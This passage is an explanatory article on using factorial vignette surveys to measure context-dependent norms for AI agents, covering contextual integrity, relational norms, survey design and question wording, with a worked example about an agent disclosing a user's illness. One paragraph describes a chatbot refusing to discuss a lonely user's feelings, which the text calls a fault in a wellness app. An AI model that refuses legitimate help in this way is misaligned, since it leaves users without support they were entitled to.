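# Factorial vignette surveys as a source of context-dependent norms for AI agents

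## What norms are and how factorial surveys measure them

In a factorial vignette survey, people judge short descriptions of hypothetical situations whose details the researcher has varied systematically. Sociologists have developed the method since the 1950s to find out what people consider fair, proper or blameworthy, and how much each detail affects their judgment. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, which are programs that read a person's mail and calendar, send messages and act on that person's behalf. What such an agent should do often depends on small details of the situation.

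Suppose an assistant can read its user's messages and calendar, and learns from them that she is at home with a relapse of ulcerative colitis and has missed her ten o'clock meeting. Someone writes to ask why. How much the assistant should disclose depends partly on who is asking. If her manager is asking in order to find a new time, "She is unwell today, would Thursday suit?" seems about right, since the manager doesn't need the name of the disease. A client might learn only that she is unavailable, while her doctor could reasonably hear everything. It also depends on whom the assistant works for. An assistant she installed on her own phone owes her discretion, while a scheduling system run by her company may have to record the absence as medical, and perhaps should not hold the diagnosis at all. The purpose of the question matters too, and a manager who wants to move the meeting may send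 the same message as one who is drawing up a list of people to lay off.

Flat rules such as "never reveal health information" and "answer whatever people ask" each get several of these cases wrong. Agents do make mistakes of this kind. In one test from *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to summarize a to-do list for the description of a Saturday brunch. It copied the whole list, including a reminder to ask a dermatologist about a follow-up biopsy. The instruction didn't exclude that item, so leaving it out depended on applying a norm about what belongs in a brunch invitation.

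### Kinds of norm

A norm is a standard, shared within a group, of what conduct is appropriate in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly defines norms as marking what is allowed, required or forbidden "for various members in different situations". For example, a nurse and a neighbor who learn of the same illness are subject to different rules.

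A norm belongs to a group, so one person's opinion does not establish it. Researchers can collect three kinds of data that are easy to confuse. A personal judgment is what a respondent reports finding acceptable. A perceived norm is what a respondent believes most others find acceptable. A descriptive norm is what people usually do. In a hypothetical office, everybody gossips about colleagues' illnesses and assumes the others do not mind, but nearly everybody privately dislikes it. The descriptive and perceived norms both favor gossip, while the personal judgments go against it. An assistant that learned how to behave by watching this office would pick up the descriptive norm and gossip despite those judgments.

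Perceived norms can sustain a practice whether or not they match people's actual opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people who follow a social norm prefer to conform on the condition that others conform too. If they stop believing that others conform, they may stop conforming themselves.

Researchers have measured differences between people's personal judgments and the norms they perceive. In *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022) asked Americans for their own policy preferences. Separately, in a game that paid participants for matching other people's answers, they asked what fellow liberals or conservatives expected them to believe. A fair number of those whose preferences did not fit their ideology knew which answer did.

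### Contextual integrity

The evidence most relevant to AI agents concerns passing on information, and many of the surveys take their factors from a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory in 2004 and developed it in a book in 2009. She claims that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social context, and that no fact is private or public in itself.

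Five parameters describe a flow. In the case of the missed meeting, the data type is the illness (or only the absence), the sender is the assistant, the subject is the user and the recipient is the manager. The fifth, the transmission principle, is the terms on which the information passes, such as confidentiality, the subject's consent or a legal requirement. Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, give the example of a patient who hands medical records to a doctor on the understanding that they stay confidential. If the recipient were the patient's boss and nothing else changed, the patient might well reconsider sharing them.

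A survey researcher can turn this scheme into scenarios almost mechanically. In one item from *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025), a study of information sharing that people might delegate to an AI, a teacher sends a student's recent test score to another student's parent over Messenger. Changing the recipient to the student's own parent creates a new item that would presumably get a very different rating.

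Purpose has no fixed place among the five parameters. *Putting mobile application privacy in context* (Martin and Shilton, 2016) lists the "why" of a flow as a separate element, whereas *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Abdi, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) counts a stated purpose as part of the transmission principle. Either choice works for a survey as long as purpose varies across the vignettes. Otherwise, respondents will assume a purpose of their own, and the researcher will not know which one.

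Norms are harder to identify for senders that did not exist when the norms formed, such as the toaster that begins to transmit data to the cloud, an example from Apthorpe and colleagues. Nissenbaum proposes judging such new flows by how they serve the aims, purposes and values of the context. An AI assistant is also a new sender. People have fairly settled views on what a human secretary may tell a caller, but it is an empirical question whether those views carry over to software that has read every email in the account. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes how computer scientists, without yet having an answer, have spent the last three years using contextual integrity to test whether language models keep secrets across contexts and to limit what agents reveal to third parties.

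### The factorial survey

The method is older than the theory and is not specific to privacy. *Improving Our Understanding of Employer Decision-Making Thanks to Factorial Survey Analysis* (McDonald, 2017) traces it to the 1951 dissertation of the American sociologist Peter Rossi. *Factorial survey* (Jasso, 2020) starts a little earlier, with comments on that dissertation by Rossi's adviser, Paul Lazarsfeld, about showing people descriptions of fictitious families with varying characteristics.

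Suppose a researcher wants to know what gives a household its social standing. Income, education and occupation are correlated in real households, so a survey about actual neighbors cannot show which of them people respond to. A researcher who invents fictitious households can pair a surgeon's job with a low income as often as with a high one. Rossi saw that this was the logic of a factorial experiment, in which the experimenter varies several causes at once and independently, and that it could be applied in a sample survey. *Measuring social judgements* (Rossi and Nock, 1982) collected early applications on topics ranging from household standing and child abuse to prison reform and distributive justice.

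*Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research* (Steiner, Atzmüller and Su, 2016) describes a survey on fair pay in Austria. Respondents judged vignettes, which are short descriptions of hypothetical situations. Each vignette described an employee, such as Mr. Lang, a 29-year-old architect with five years of experience who had taken three months of parental leave, and respondents stated a fair income for that employee. The features that vary across vignettes are called factors, and the values a factor takes are its levels. In this survey, gender had two levels, while education, experience, industry and parental leave had three each. The vignette universe is the set of all vignettes that the levels can form, here 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162. That is too many for one person to judge carefully, so each respondent received a deck, the set of vignettes given to one person,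 of nine.

The universe of possible vignettes grows quickly as characteristics are added. Ten incomes, fifty occupations for each of two spouses, two races and ten family sizes make half a million possible households. Rossi therefore drew a small random sample from the universe for each respondent and pooled the answers.

For an AI agent, one combination of levels is a context, such as a personal assistant telling a manager about an illness in order to reschedule a meeting. Suppose that respondents rate four contexts of this kind from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable), with these invented averages:

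| Recipient | To reschedule | Out of curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Client | 0.0 | −1.0 |

A main effect is the average change in judgments when one factor changes, taken over the levels of all the others. Rescheduling averages 0.75 and curiosity −0.75, so the main effect of purpose is 1.5 points. The main effect of recipient is 1 point. Each purpose occurs equally often with each recipient, so neither factor biases the estimate of the other's main effect. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Purpose and recipient interact here because rescheduling scores 2 points higher than curiosity when the manager asks, but only 1 point higher when the client does. A designer who knew only the main effects would expect telling a client in order to reschedule to score 0.25. If the true score were slightly below zero, that prediction would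 be on the wrong side of neutral.

Guillermina Jasso, a sociologist at New York University, gave the method a formal framework. Jasso (2006), in *Factorial Survey Methods for Studying Beliefs and Judgments*, treats each respondent's judgments as the output of an equation, which in its simplest form is

rating = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Each x records whether a level is present in the vignette, each b is the weight this respondent gives it, and a is the respondent's starting point. Jasso calls these "equations-inside-the-head". The researcher estimates them, tests whether different people share the same one, and then looks for what explains the differences and what follows from them. Jasso applies the framework both to positive beliefs about how the world works, such as adolescents' ideas of what makes a marriage happy, and to normative judgments about how it ought to work, such as people's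 judgments of just earnings. Researchers surveying people about AI agents need to specify which of the two they are measuring, because "would an assistant tell the manager?" and "should it?" call for different equations.

Jasso and Opp (1997), in *Probing the Character of Norms*, used a factorial survey to describe norms about political action in Leipzig in 1993. They measured whether a norm prescribes or forbids action, whether it holds under all circumstances, how strongly individuals subscribe to it and how widely they share it. Over two-thirds of the norms were bipolar, meaning that they prescribed action in some circumstances and forbade it in others. Almost 23 percent only prescribed action. Prohibitions were rarer but stronger, and people disagreed about the content of the norms. If norms for AI assistants are similar, a list of unconditional rules will miss most of them, though political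 protest is very different from assistant tasks such as handling office email.

One problem with asking people directly what matters to them is that they give the respectable answer. Steiner and colleagues expected that most Austrians, asked directly whether women should earn as much as men for the same job, would say yes. They therefore had each respondent judge either only men or only women, so respondents could not tell that gender was at issue. The researchers found the gap between judgments about men and about women by comparing the two groups. Vignettes do not remove this problem entirely, and McDonald warns that respondents may quickly work out what a survey is about.

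People also often cannot say how they weigh one consideration against another, even when they weigh them consistently. And a question like "do you care about privacy?" specifies no recipient, data or purpose, so an assistant cannot infer from a yes whether it should mention an employee's colitis to their manager.

### The first privacy surveys

Martin and Shilton asked the same people both the general question and the specific ones. They recruited 1,925 Americans in four rounds between May 2013 and February 2014 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person rated 40 vignettes about mobile apps, for 77,480 ratings in total. About half read about targeted advertising and half about tracking. The vignettes varied the kind of app, the data, who collected it and what happened to it afterwards. Respondents moved a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they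 agreed that "This application meets my privacy expectations."

Respondents said beforehand that privacy was important to them, with average agreement of about 79 points, but their answers did little to predict how they rated the vignettes. Age, gender, trust in apps and the stated importance of privacy together explained 4.8 percent of the variance in the advertising ratings and 7.4 percent in the tracking ratings. In the advertising survey, the type of data explained 25.8 percent. An advertisement based on the phone's contact list scored 70 points lower than one based on age and gender. By Martin and Shilton's estimates, a respondent who rated the importance of privacy 50 points higher than another would score the same advertisement only about 13 points lower.

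Such percentages depend partly on which other factors the researcher varies, so they are not fixed facts about what people care about. In the tracking survey, the type of data explained only 2.9 percent of the variance because the vignettes also varied whether the company sold the data on, which had a much larger effect than the other factors.

The effect of the kind of app on the advertising ratings depended on what information was used. Using a person's location raised the ratings of weather and navigation apps and lowered those of games and social apps. Respondents tolerated the use of information about friends in social apps and games but objected to it in banking and symptom-checking apps. Because these effects largely cancel in the average, the kind of app on its own explained only about a third of one percent of the variance in the ratings, which understates how much context matters.

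Apthorpe and colleagues built their survey on the five parameters. They combined household devices, data types, recipients and transmission principles, then removed combinations that made no sense, such as a refrigerator reporting its owner's heart rate. This left 3,840 flows, which they divided into 48 sets, each about one device and one type of data. Each participant received one set, and the 1,731 American adults who passed an attention check rated the flows from −2 to 2. The whole survey took under six hours and cost $2,800, which helped show that researchers could measure large numbers of norms at once.

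Consent was the only condition that made flows acceptable on average for every recipient, with scores from 0.58 to 1.38. Flows for advertising were unacceptable for every recipient, with scores of −1.24 or below. An emergency made flows acceptable for every recipient except government intelligence agencies. Averages for pairs of recipient and condition ranged from −1.53 to 1.38, while averages for pairs of device and data type ranged only from −0.87 to −0.23. People may care more about who gets the data and on what terms than about what the data are, but the survey's layout may also have contributed to this difference. Participants saw the recipients and conditions one beneath another in a grid, which made differences between them easy to notice, while each participant saw only one device and one type of data.

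In a 2021 study, Abdi and colleagues surveyed 1,738 people about home voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which pass spoken requests to their maker and to outside companies. About half of the respondents used such assistants. The researchers wrote 120 scenarios covering 15 types of data and showed each person 24, with several recipients or conditions to rate in each. The recipient affected the acceptability of a data flow most, both when it was another person and when it was a company or agency. Close relationships greatly increased acceptance. The odds that respondents accepted a flow to a partner were roughly 26 times the odds for visitors in general. Stating a purpose raised the odds of acceptance by about half when the recipient was another person. Even so, respondents rejected most flows of some types of data, including 87 percent of flows of banking details to other people, excluding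 neutral answers.

Relevance also mattered. Respondents generally accepted sending their email to an add-on that reads email aloud, and rejected sending it to one that plays music. This is similar to the missed meeting, where the manager's need to reschedule justifies telling the manager some of the details but not all of them.

All three surveys date from a period when devices forwarded data by fixed rules and did not compose their own replies. They collected respondents' personal judgments, not their beliefs about what others would accept, although two of the surveys called the averages norms. An average near zero could come from an indifferent population or an evenly divided one, and only the indifferent population would not object to whatever an assistant did. Martin and Shilton's wording is also ambiguous, because a practice can fail to meet a person's expectations by being wrong or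 merely by being surprising. They acknowledge that the collection of contact lists and photographs may have drawn the lowest ratings because respondents found it especially sensitive or because they did not know that apps could do it.

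## Choosing the factors and writing the vignettes

The early privacy surveys took most of their factors from contextual integrity. A survey about AI agents also has to cover role, relationship and purpose. To use these as factors, researchers must first give each one specific levels that a respondent can understand from a sentence or two.

"Role" is the most ambiguous of the three. It can mean the agent's job, such as tutoring or scheduling. It can also mean the relationship between the people in the scene, such as manager and employee, or the position from which the respondent judges the scene.

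Changing only the agent's job can reverse a judgment about its behavior. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who tells a chatbot about feeling lonely and depressed. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss the user's personal life and recommends looking for support elsewhere. This reply looks like a fault if the chatbot is a mental health screener in a wellness app, but it may look like a sensible limit if the chatbot is a math tutor or a financial adviser.

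The position a vignette gives the respondent is easy to overlook. Someone who imagines being the sick employee may want the agent to say less than someone who imagines being the manager whose meeting the employee is missing. If some vignettes begin "You are at home ill" and others "An employee is at home ill", the researcher has accidentally added a factor. It is safer to use the same position throughout, or to assign positions at random and record them.

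### The relational norms framework

Earp and colleagues offer a way to describe relationships that helps in choosing levels. In their account, a relationship can serve four "cooperative functions", each of which is a socially accepted solution to a problem that keeps arising when people deal with each other. A relational norm is the expectation that a certain type of relationship should, or should not, serve one of these functions. Such expectations vary in strength and from one society to another. Friends and teachers differ roughly as follows:

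| Function | What it involves | Close friends | Teacher and student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Helping in response to need, without expecting a particular return | Expected | Expected of the teacher |
| Transaction | Exchanging benefits and keeping track of who owes what | Discouraged | Sometimes in the background, as with a paid tutor |
| Hierarchy | One side directs and the other follows, within limits | Usually absent | Expected, with the teacher in charge |
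| Mating | Sexual or romantic bonds | Usually discouraged | Discouraged |

Both friends and teachers should care about a student, but a teacher may also override what the student wants now for the student's long-term good. A teacher who learns that a pupil has stopped doing homework might therefore be right to tell the parents, whereas a friend who did so would probably seem disloyal. The framework suggests why the same fact can be shared with one recipient and not another, although it is not a theory of privacy.

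*How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) had earlier measured these profiles by asking 423 Americans how far each of 20 relationships should serve each function, on a scale from −100 to 100. Boss and employee averaged 85 for hierarchy, 8 for care and −92 for mating. Housemates averaged 87 for reciprocity, the function that transaction later replaced, and 25 for care. The profiles predicted how wrong another 1,320 Americans found various actions within a relationship, and did so better than social closeness, interdependence or genetic relatedness. *Author Correction* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2024) fixed several reporting errors in the paper.

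Profiles like these can keep a researcher from choosing levels that are too alike. In the 2021 data, the relationships between teacher and student, boss and employee, and parent and young child fell into the same cluster because each pairs people of very unequal authority. A researcher who included only a teacher, a manager and a parent as recipients would learn little about relationships between equals.

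The levels themselves should still be concrete relationships. "Her doctor" is less ambiguous than "a reciprocal relationship", which a respondent could take to mean either coordination between people of similar status or with similar claims, or tit-for-tat exchange. Romantic partners averaged 85 for reciprocity in 2021, when the researchers used the first definition. The 2025 paper calls tit-for-tat exchange "transaction" and describes partners as typically avoiding it. The two findings are compatible because the definitions differ.

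Earp and colleagues doubt that human norms will carry over fully to AI. They assume that present systems feel nothing and have no welfare. On that assumption, care runs only one way, because an AI companion can meet a person's needs but has no such needs itself. The user can't repay the companion either, and the actual transaction is with the company that provides it. In a hierarchy, giving orders legitimately may require the ability to take responsibility for them, which AI systems arguably lack. This is also a problem when an AI takes orders, since people expect a good human subordinate to refuse an unethical instruction and to answer for that decision.

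The provider is a third party in most of these relationships, somewhat like an insurer in the relationship between a doctor and a patient. It can also change the relationship without asking. For example, after an update, the companion app Replika stopped returning its users' sexual advances, which distressed some users.

Earp and colleagues separate these claims about what AI systems are like from the question of what people believe, or act as though they believe. Students might come to feel that they ought to obey a skilled AI teacher, whatever philosophers conclude about its authority. A survey can measure that feeling but cannot settle whether it is justified, and Earp and colleagues say their framework cannot settle it either.

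### An agent discloses an illness

Suppose a researcher wants to know when an agent may disclose its user's illness. Three factors with two levels each are enough to show how the design works. The user is Anna, and each level corresponds to a fixed piece of text:

| Factor | Level | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the agent works for | User | "Anna chose the agent, and it follows her instructions." |
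| | Employer | "Anna's employer chose the agent, and it follows the employer's instructions." |
| Recipient | Doctor | "her new doctor" |
| | Manager | "her new manager" |
| Purpose | Treatment | "to arrange treatment for her today" |
| | Scheduling | "to arrange another call with her today" |

The vignette universe contains 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. In one of them, Anna's own agent tells her manager about the illness for the sake of scheduling:

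> Anna works for a company that has a clinic for its staff. An AI agent reads the messages and calendar in her work account and sends replies without anyone checking them first. Anna chose the agent, and it follows her instructions. Today she is at home with a flare-up of ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel disease, and has missed a ten o'clock call with her new manager, who does not know about the disease. Nobody has told the agent whether it may mention her illness. Her manager asks why she missed the call, in order to arrange another call with her today. The agent replies that Anna is at home with a flare-up of ulcerative colitis.

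Changing all three factors gives the opposite corner of the design:

> Anna works for a company that has a clinic for its staff. An AI agent reads the messages and calendar in her work account and answers messages without anyone checking its replies first. Anna's employer chose the agent, and it follows the employer's instructions. Today Anna is at home with a flare-up of ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel disease, and has missed a ten o'clock call with her new doctor, who does not know about the disease. Nobody has told the agent whether it may mention her illness. Her doctor asks why she missed the call, in order to arrange treatment for her today. The agent replies that Anna is at home with a flare-up of ulcerative colitis.

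Doctors mostly ask about illness in order to treat it, and managers mostly ask in order to organize work. Like Rossi's fictitious households, the design breaks up these pairings by also including a doctor who only wants to arrange another call and a manager who wants to get Anna treated.

Everything else stays the same. The agent handles correspondence, the respondent is an onlooker, and the agent always names the disease. A researcher could also vary the reply, for instance by having a language model generate variants, but adding even one vaguer version ("Anna is unwell") would double the number of contexts to sixteen.

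### Implausible cases and too many factors

The weakest pairing in this design is the manager who asks in order to arrange treatment. Managers don't treat people, so respondents might find the scene silly without some explanation. All eight vignettes include a company clinic to make this pairing believable. Because the clinic is in every vignette, it can't account for a difference between them.

Deleting the awkward pairing would leave six contexts, with treatment occurring only with the doctor. Recipient and purpose would then have a correlation of 0.5, and the researcher couldn't measure how a medical purpose changes judgments about telling a manager. Researchers should delete impossible combinations, but they can often find a way to keep unusual ones.

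Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig (2009), in *Komplexität von Vignetten, Lerneffekte und Plausibilität im Faktoriellen Survey*, tested how much harm unusual combinations do and what effect adding factors has. In an online experiment, 460 students at German universities gave 3,480 ratings of fictitious people's incomes on a scale from 1 (unfairly low) through 6 (fair) to 11 (unfairly high). About half of the students read vignettes with five factors: age, gender, qualifications, occupation and income. The others read the same vignettes with seven more factors, including job performance, the size of the firm and the number of children. Each student received seven or ten vignettes in random order.

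Students could handle twelve factors, but individual factors had less effect on their ratings. A university degree lowered the rating by 1.13 points in vignettes with five factors, but by only 0.62 in vignettes with twelve. A lower rating meant that students thought the person deserved more money. The effect of occupational prestige also shrank. The ratings were still about as consistent with twelve factors as with five, since the original five explained 45 percent of the variance in the long vignettes and 47 percent in the short ones. The students seem to have simplified the task by consistently giving some details less weight. Only 23 of the 558 people who opened the survey left during the vignettes.

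Auspurg and colleagues' results count against treating a high share of explained variance as evidence that a survey includes everything that matters to respondents, as researchers sometimes do. Five of the seven added factors had detectable effects on the ratings, but including all seven raised the explained variance only from 45 to 49 percent. In a survey about AI agents, the chosen factors could likewise predict the ratings well even if the survey omitted something important, such as whether the user had consented.

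For the implausible cases, Auspurg and colleagues kept combinations that were rare but possible, such as lawyers without a degree. Because the order was random, students met their first such case at different points, and the researchers compared ratings given before that point with ratings given from then on. The odd details had less effect on the later ratings, although the researchers had expected people to fix on them, as a critic of the method had predicted in 1980. The effect of a university degree fell from 1.39 points to 0.78 once students had seen someone without the qualifications for their job. When the researchers instead defined implausible cases by incomes far from the real average for the occupation, the effect of income fell by about two-thirds.

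The drop for income is hard to interpret because, by definition, students saw no extreme incomes before their first implausible case. After it, incomes could reach 15,000 euros a month, but a rating could not rise above 11 however unfair the income seemed. The result for education does not depend on such extremes. The researchers suggest that students took the suspect details less seriously, but admit that this explanation is ad hoc and needs replication. If it is right, one absurd request from a manager could lead respondents to discount purpose in every later vignette, and a researcher using those ratings would wrongly conclude that purpose hardly matters.

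Most factorial surveys use five to seven factors, though Auspurg and colleagues found some with as few as three and as many as 21. The usual justification is a rule of thumb that people can handle about seven pieces of information at once. Jasso's more useful advice is to include only factors that theory, earlier studies or everyday observation suggest matter. Effects shrink as vignettes become more detailed, so effect sizes are comparable across surveys only if their vignettes are similarly complex.

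### Unstated details and levels that change several things

Very short vignettes also cause problems, because respondents fill in the missing details themselves. In a survey on fair pay that omits work experience, one respondent may imagine a beginner and another a veteran. Auspurg and colleagues cite a study in which students judged the same vignettes three times, and their answers were more stable when the vignettes had eight factors than when they had five.

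In Anna's case, respondents might wonder whether she minds people knowing about her disease, whether she gets on with her manager, or whether she has given the agent permission. Guesses unrelated to the factors would only make the ratings noisier, but guesses often depend on the factors. For example, someone who reads that the employer chose the agent may infer that the employer is monitoring staff, and may then object to the monitoring more than to the disclosure. The vignettes state that nobody has given the agent an instruction about the illness, so respondents don't have to guess about permission. They don't specify whether Anna minds people knowing, which is a weakness if respondents imagine her as more private with a manager than with a doctor.

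Changing the level of one factor can also change things the researcher meant to hold constant. In a careless version of the example, Anna misses either a check-up with her regular doctor or a budget meeting with her manager. The doctor already knows about the colitis and the manager doesn't, so changing the recipient also changes how much the reply reveals, as well as the kind of appointment. In the vignettes above, both recipients are new, neither knows about the disease, and Anna misses the same kind of call. Both purposes, treatment and scheduling, include the word "today" so that they have the same explicit deadline.

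Some differences between recipients can't be removed because they are part of the role. Doctors have a duty of confidentiality, for example, and managers have power over people's jobs. The effect of changing the recipient therefore combines the effects of all these differences. That is good enough for an agent that has to choose between telling a doctor and telling a manager, but it doesn't show that confidentiality is the reason for any difference in people's judgments. A researcher who wants to know the reason has to vary confidentiality separately, perhaps by having the manager promise to keep the answer private.

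### What an unfamiliar agent adds

Respondents know roughly what a human secretary can do, who supervises one and who gets into trouble when something goes wrong, but they don't have the same background knowledge about AI agents. They may wonder whether the agent can tell that the message came from the doctor, whether Anna can see what it sent, and whether its maker keeps a copy. If the agent makes a mistake, they may blame Anna, her employer or the maker.

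People do not have a steady view of what kind of thing AI is. The knowledge workers in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) described AI in practical terms but often treated it as more than a tool. Some were surprised to see colleagues form "friend-like relationships" with it. In *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), users of AI companions were unsure whether norms such as loyalty and exclusivity apply to a partner that isn't human. An office agent invites less attachment than a companion, but people have had little time to settle what is proper for either.

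Respondents who share a norm can still rate a vignette differently if they make different assumptions about the agent. Suppose half the respondents assume that the personnel department can read everything the employer's agent writes, and the other half assume that it can't. Both groups might believe that personnel staff should not see diagnoses, yet their ratings would differ. The researcher would report a disputed norm when the respondents disagreed only about how the software works.

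The obvious remedy is to describe the agent, and Anna's vignettes state what it reads, whose instructions it follows and that nobody checks its replies. But every added sentence draws respondents' attention away from the factors. Details that never vary can go on an introductory page that respondents read once. If a detail is likely to change the judgment, such as whether the user can review messages before the agent sends them, it may be worth varying as a factor.

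*The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a human and an AI in the same role and asking the same question about both, for instance how important it is for a human or an AI teacher to encourage a student. It also proposes asking how the student should treat the teacher. Adding a human assistant to Anna's case would double the eight contexts to sixteen and show whether people object to the disclosure itself or to software making it. The problem of mixed levels is acute in this comparison, since a human and an AI differ in memory, speed and accountability at once. Reinecke and colleagues therefore suggest also varying how the vignettes describe the AI's capacities, because people differ in what they believe about them.

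### Pretests and manipulation checks

A pretest is a trial of the vignettes on a small number of people before the main survey. Auspurg and colleagues drew on about 60 interviews with people of varied ages and education, and these interviews identified vignettes about lawyers without degrees as a problem. Some interviewees were angry, and one asked who thought up such nonsense. The main survey's low dropout rate would not have revealed this problem.

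For Anna's case, an interviewer could ask people to retell the scene and then say what they had assumed. The interviewer could also ask who else can read the agent's messages, whether Anna could have stopped the reply, and who should apologize if it was a mistake. If people who read about the employer's agent keep mentioning surveillance, the factor is changing more than the agent's loyalty. The researcher can then either state in the vignette who has access to the messages, or accept the factor's wider meaning and report it.

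Raters can also check the material without judging whether the conduct is right. Before their 2021 study of moral judgments, Earp and colleagues had 15 trained judges rate how far each of 86 actions would weaken or strengthen the functions of care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating. They told the judges to ignore whether the actions were wrong. The judges agreed closely, and the researchers used the ratings to select 12 actions, three for each function. Raters could similarly say how medical or how administrative each request about Anna seems, and how likely such a request would be in a real office.

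A manipulation check is a question that tests whether respondents noticed a level and understood it as intended. After a vignette, researchers might ask whose instructions the agent follows and why the manager wrote. Suppose 95 percent of respondents recall the recipient but only 60 percent recall whom the agent works for, when 50 percent would get that right by guessing. A small effect of the agent's loyalty would be weak evidence about people's norms, because many respondents did not register whom the agent works for.

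It also helps to ask respondents about something the factors should not affect, such as how capable the agent is. If they rate the agent as more capable when it writes to a doctor than when it writes to a manager, the recipient factor has changed how they see the agent.

Comprehension checks draw attention to the factors, so they belong after the last rating or in a separate sample. Dropping everyone who fails a check is also risky, because if the employer's version is harder to understand, more of its readers will fail, and those who remain will no longer be comparable with readers of the other version. Rewriting the confusing sentence before the main survey avoids this problem.

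## Choosing the question respondents answer

After respondents read that an agent told Anna's manager about her colitis, the researcher can ask them about it in several ways. One respondent might hate the idea of this happening to them, still find it acceptable, wish the agent had been vaguer, and suspect that most people would see no problem. These answers are consistent with each other, but an agent would behave differently depending on which one it followed.

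| Question | What the answer measures | How it could mislead in Anna's case |
|---|---|---|
| "Would you be comfortable with this?" | The respondent's feelings about being involved | People who are shy about illness may dislike telling even a doctor |
| "Is this acceptable?" | A personal judgment of one action | Several replies may be acceptable, including clumsy ones |
| "What should the agent do?" | A personal judgment of which action is best | The answer gives no information about the other replies |
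| "What do most people find acceptable?" | A perceived norm | Respondents may be wrong about most people |

None of the four measures a descriptive norm. For that, the researcher would have to ask what assistants usually do, or observe them.

Questions about comfort are the least suited to measuring norms. An employee may feel uncomfortable when a colleague reports a safety violation to their manager and still think the colleague was right. Answers about comfort help predict whether people will use an agent, but they don't show what the manager can reasonably expect to know.

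Smaller differences in wording matter too. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025), a review of how economists measure norms, warns that "fair", "should" and "appropriate" can each steer respondents to a different norm. For instance, when people contribute to a common fund, one norm favors equal contributions and another favors proportional ones. A respondent who knows both may think mainly of the proportional norm if asked what is fair.

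"Socially appropriate", the usual phrase in economics, is ambiguous in another way. Some respondents will report their own moral view, and others will report what they think society approves of. A researcher who wants personal judgments should therefore ask "How acceptable do you personally find this?"

### Yes or no, ratings, and choices

Yes/no questions are easy to answer but give little detail. Suppose 70 percent of respondents accept telling the manager that Anna is unwell, and the same share accept saying only that she is unavailable. They may like both replies equally, or they may think one is right and tolerate the other. If the survey asks for the single best action instead, respondents have to choose one even if they are indifferent, and the researcher may then report a norm where none exists.

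Most factorial surveys use rating scales, which show degrees of approval. The usual analysis treats the ratings as equally spaced, so that moving from −2 to −1 means as much as moving from 0 to 1. Lang (2020), in *Scaling Level of Responses, Heaping and Censoring in Factorial Surveys*, tested this assumption with 225 students who rated fictitious internships. The students also rated the differences between pairs of internships directly. If the steps were equal, the two sets of answers would have matched, but their average correlation was only 0.45. For 11 percent of the students, the ratings did not even put the differences in a consistent order.

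Ratings also cluster at a few values. Lang analyzed a 2008 German survey in which respondents each judged the earnings of 25 fictitious people. They said whether the earnings were just and, if not, whether they were too low or too high, and then rated the injustice from 1 to 100. This allowed 201 possible answers, but respondents used only 8.5 different values on average, and 65 percent of them used only multiples of ten. Of the 26,650 ratings, 35 percent were exactly "just", 12 percent were at the extreme for underpayment and 8 percent were at the extreme for overpayment.

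Lang's explanation is that people use quick rules to sort cases into a few categories and do not weigh every detail. If so, finer scales would not help much. In the internship survey, neither a 21-point scale nor a slider produced more evenly spaced ratings or less clustering than an 11-point scale.

The estimated effects of the vignette factors stayed about the same whether or not Lang's models allowed for clustering in the middle of the scale. Differences between groups of respondents were less robust. Clustering at an endpoint is more serious. In a survey on inheritance tax, where 34 percent of ratings were at the "much too high" end of the scale, the estimated effects of some vignette factors depended on the model. Most of those ratings came from a minority who rejected nearly every tax they saw.

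The same could happen with disclosures of illness. If most respondents already give −2 to an agent that tells a client Anna's diagnosis out of mere curiosity, they can't go any lower when the client is also a gossip. The researcher would wrongly conclude that gossiping doesn't matter. A pretest can show that ratings are clustered at the bottom of the scale in time to choose less extreme levels. Unequal steps between scale points also affect interactions. For example, the interaction between purpose and recipient in the invented ratings for managers and clients is meaningful only if the steps are similar in size.

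In a third format, respondents choose between two options, as in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. This resembles the agent's task, which is to send one reply and not another. It also prevents respondents from approving of everything. But a choice only ranks the options. If respondents must choose between giving a client the diagnosis and ignoring the client's message, most may choose silence and still consider it rude. For an agent that can ask its user before replying, it also matters whether the best available reply is good enough to send. Having respondents rate every reply, including "ask Anna first", shows both how the replies rank and whether the best one is acceptable.

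### Paying people to match the most common answer

Asking what most people think creates a new difficulty, because respondents have little reason to think hard about other people's views. In 2013 the economists Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, proposed paying them for it. Groenendyk and colleagues' matching game followed this method, which works as follows:

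1. Respondents read about a situation and all the actions open to the person in it.
2. They rate each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. There is no neutral option, because people who are trying to match each other might all settle on the middle.
3. The researcher draws one situation and one action at random and finds the most common rating for it. Everyone who gave that rating receives a bonus, which was $5 or $10 in the original study.
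4. The researcher converts the four ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and averages them for each action.

Respondents who personally approve of an action but expect others to condemn it earn more, on average, by condemning it. Any rating can win the bonus if enough people choose it, because the bonus doesn't depend on any outside fact about the norm. Krupka and Weber assumed that respondents would look for an answer that stands out to everybody (a "focal point" in game theory) and that a shared norm would provide one.

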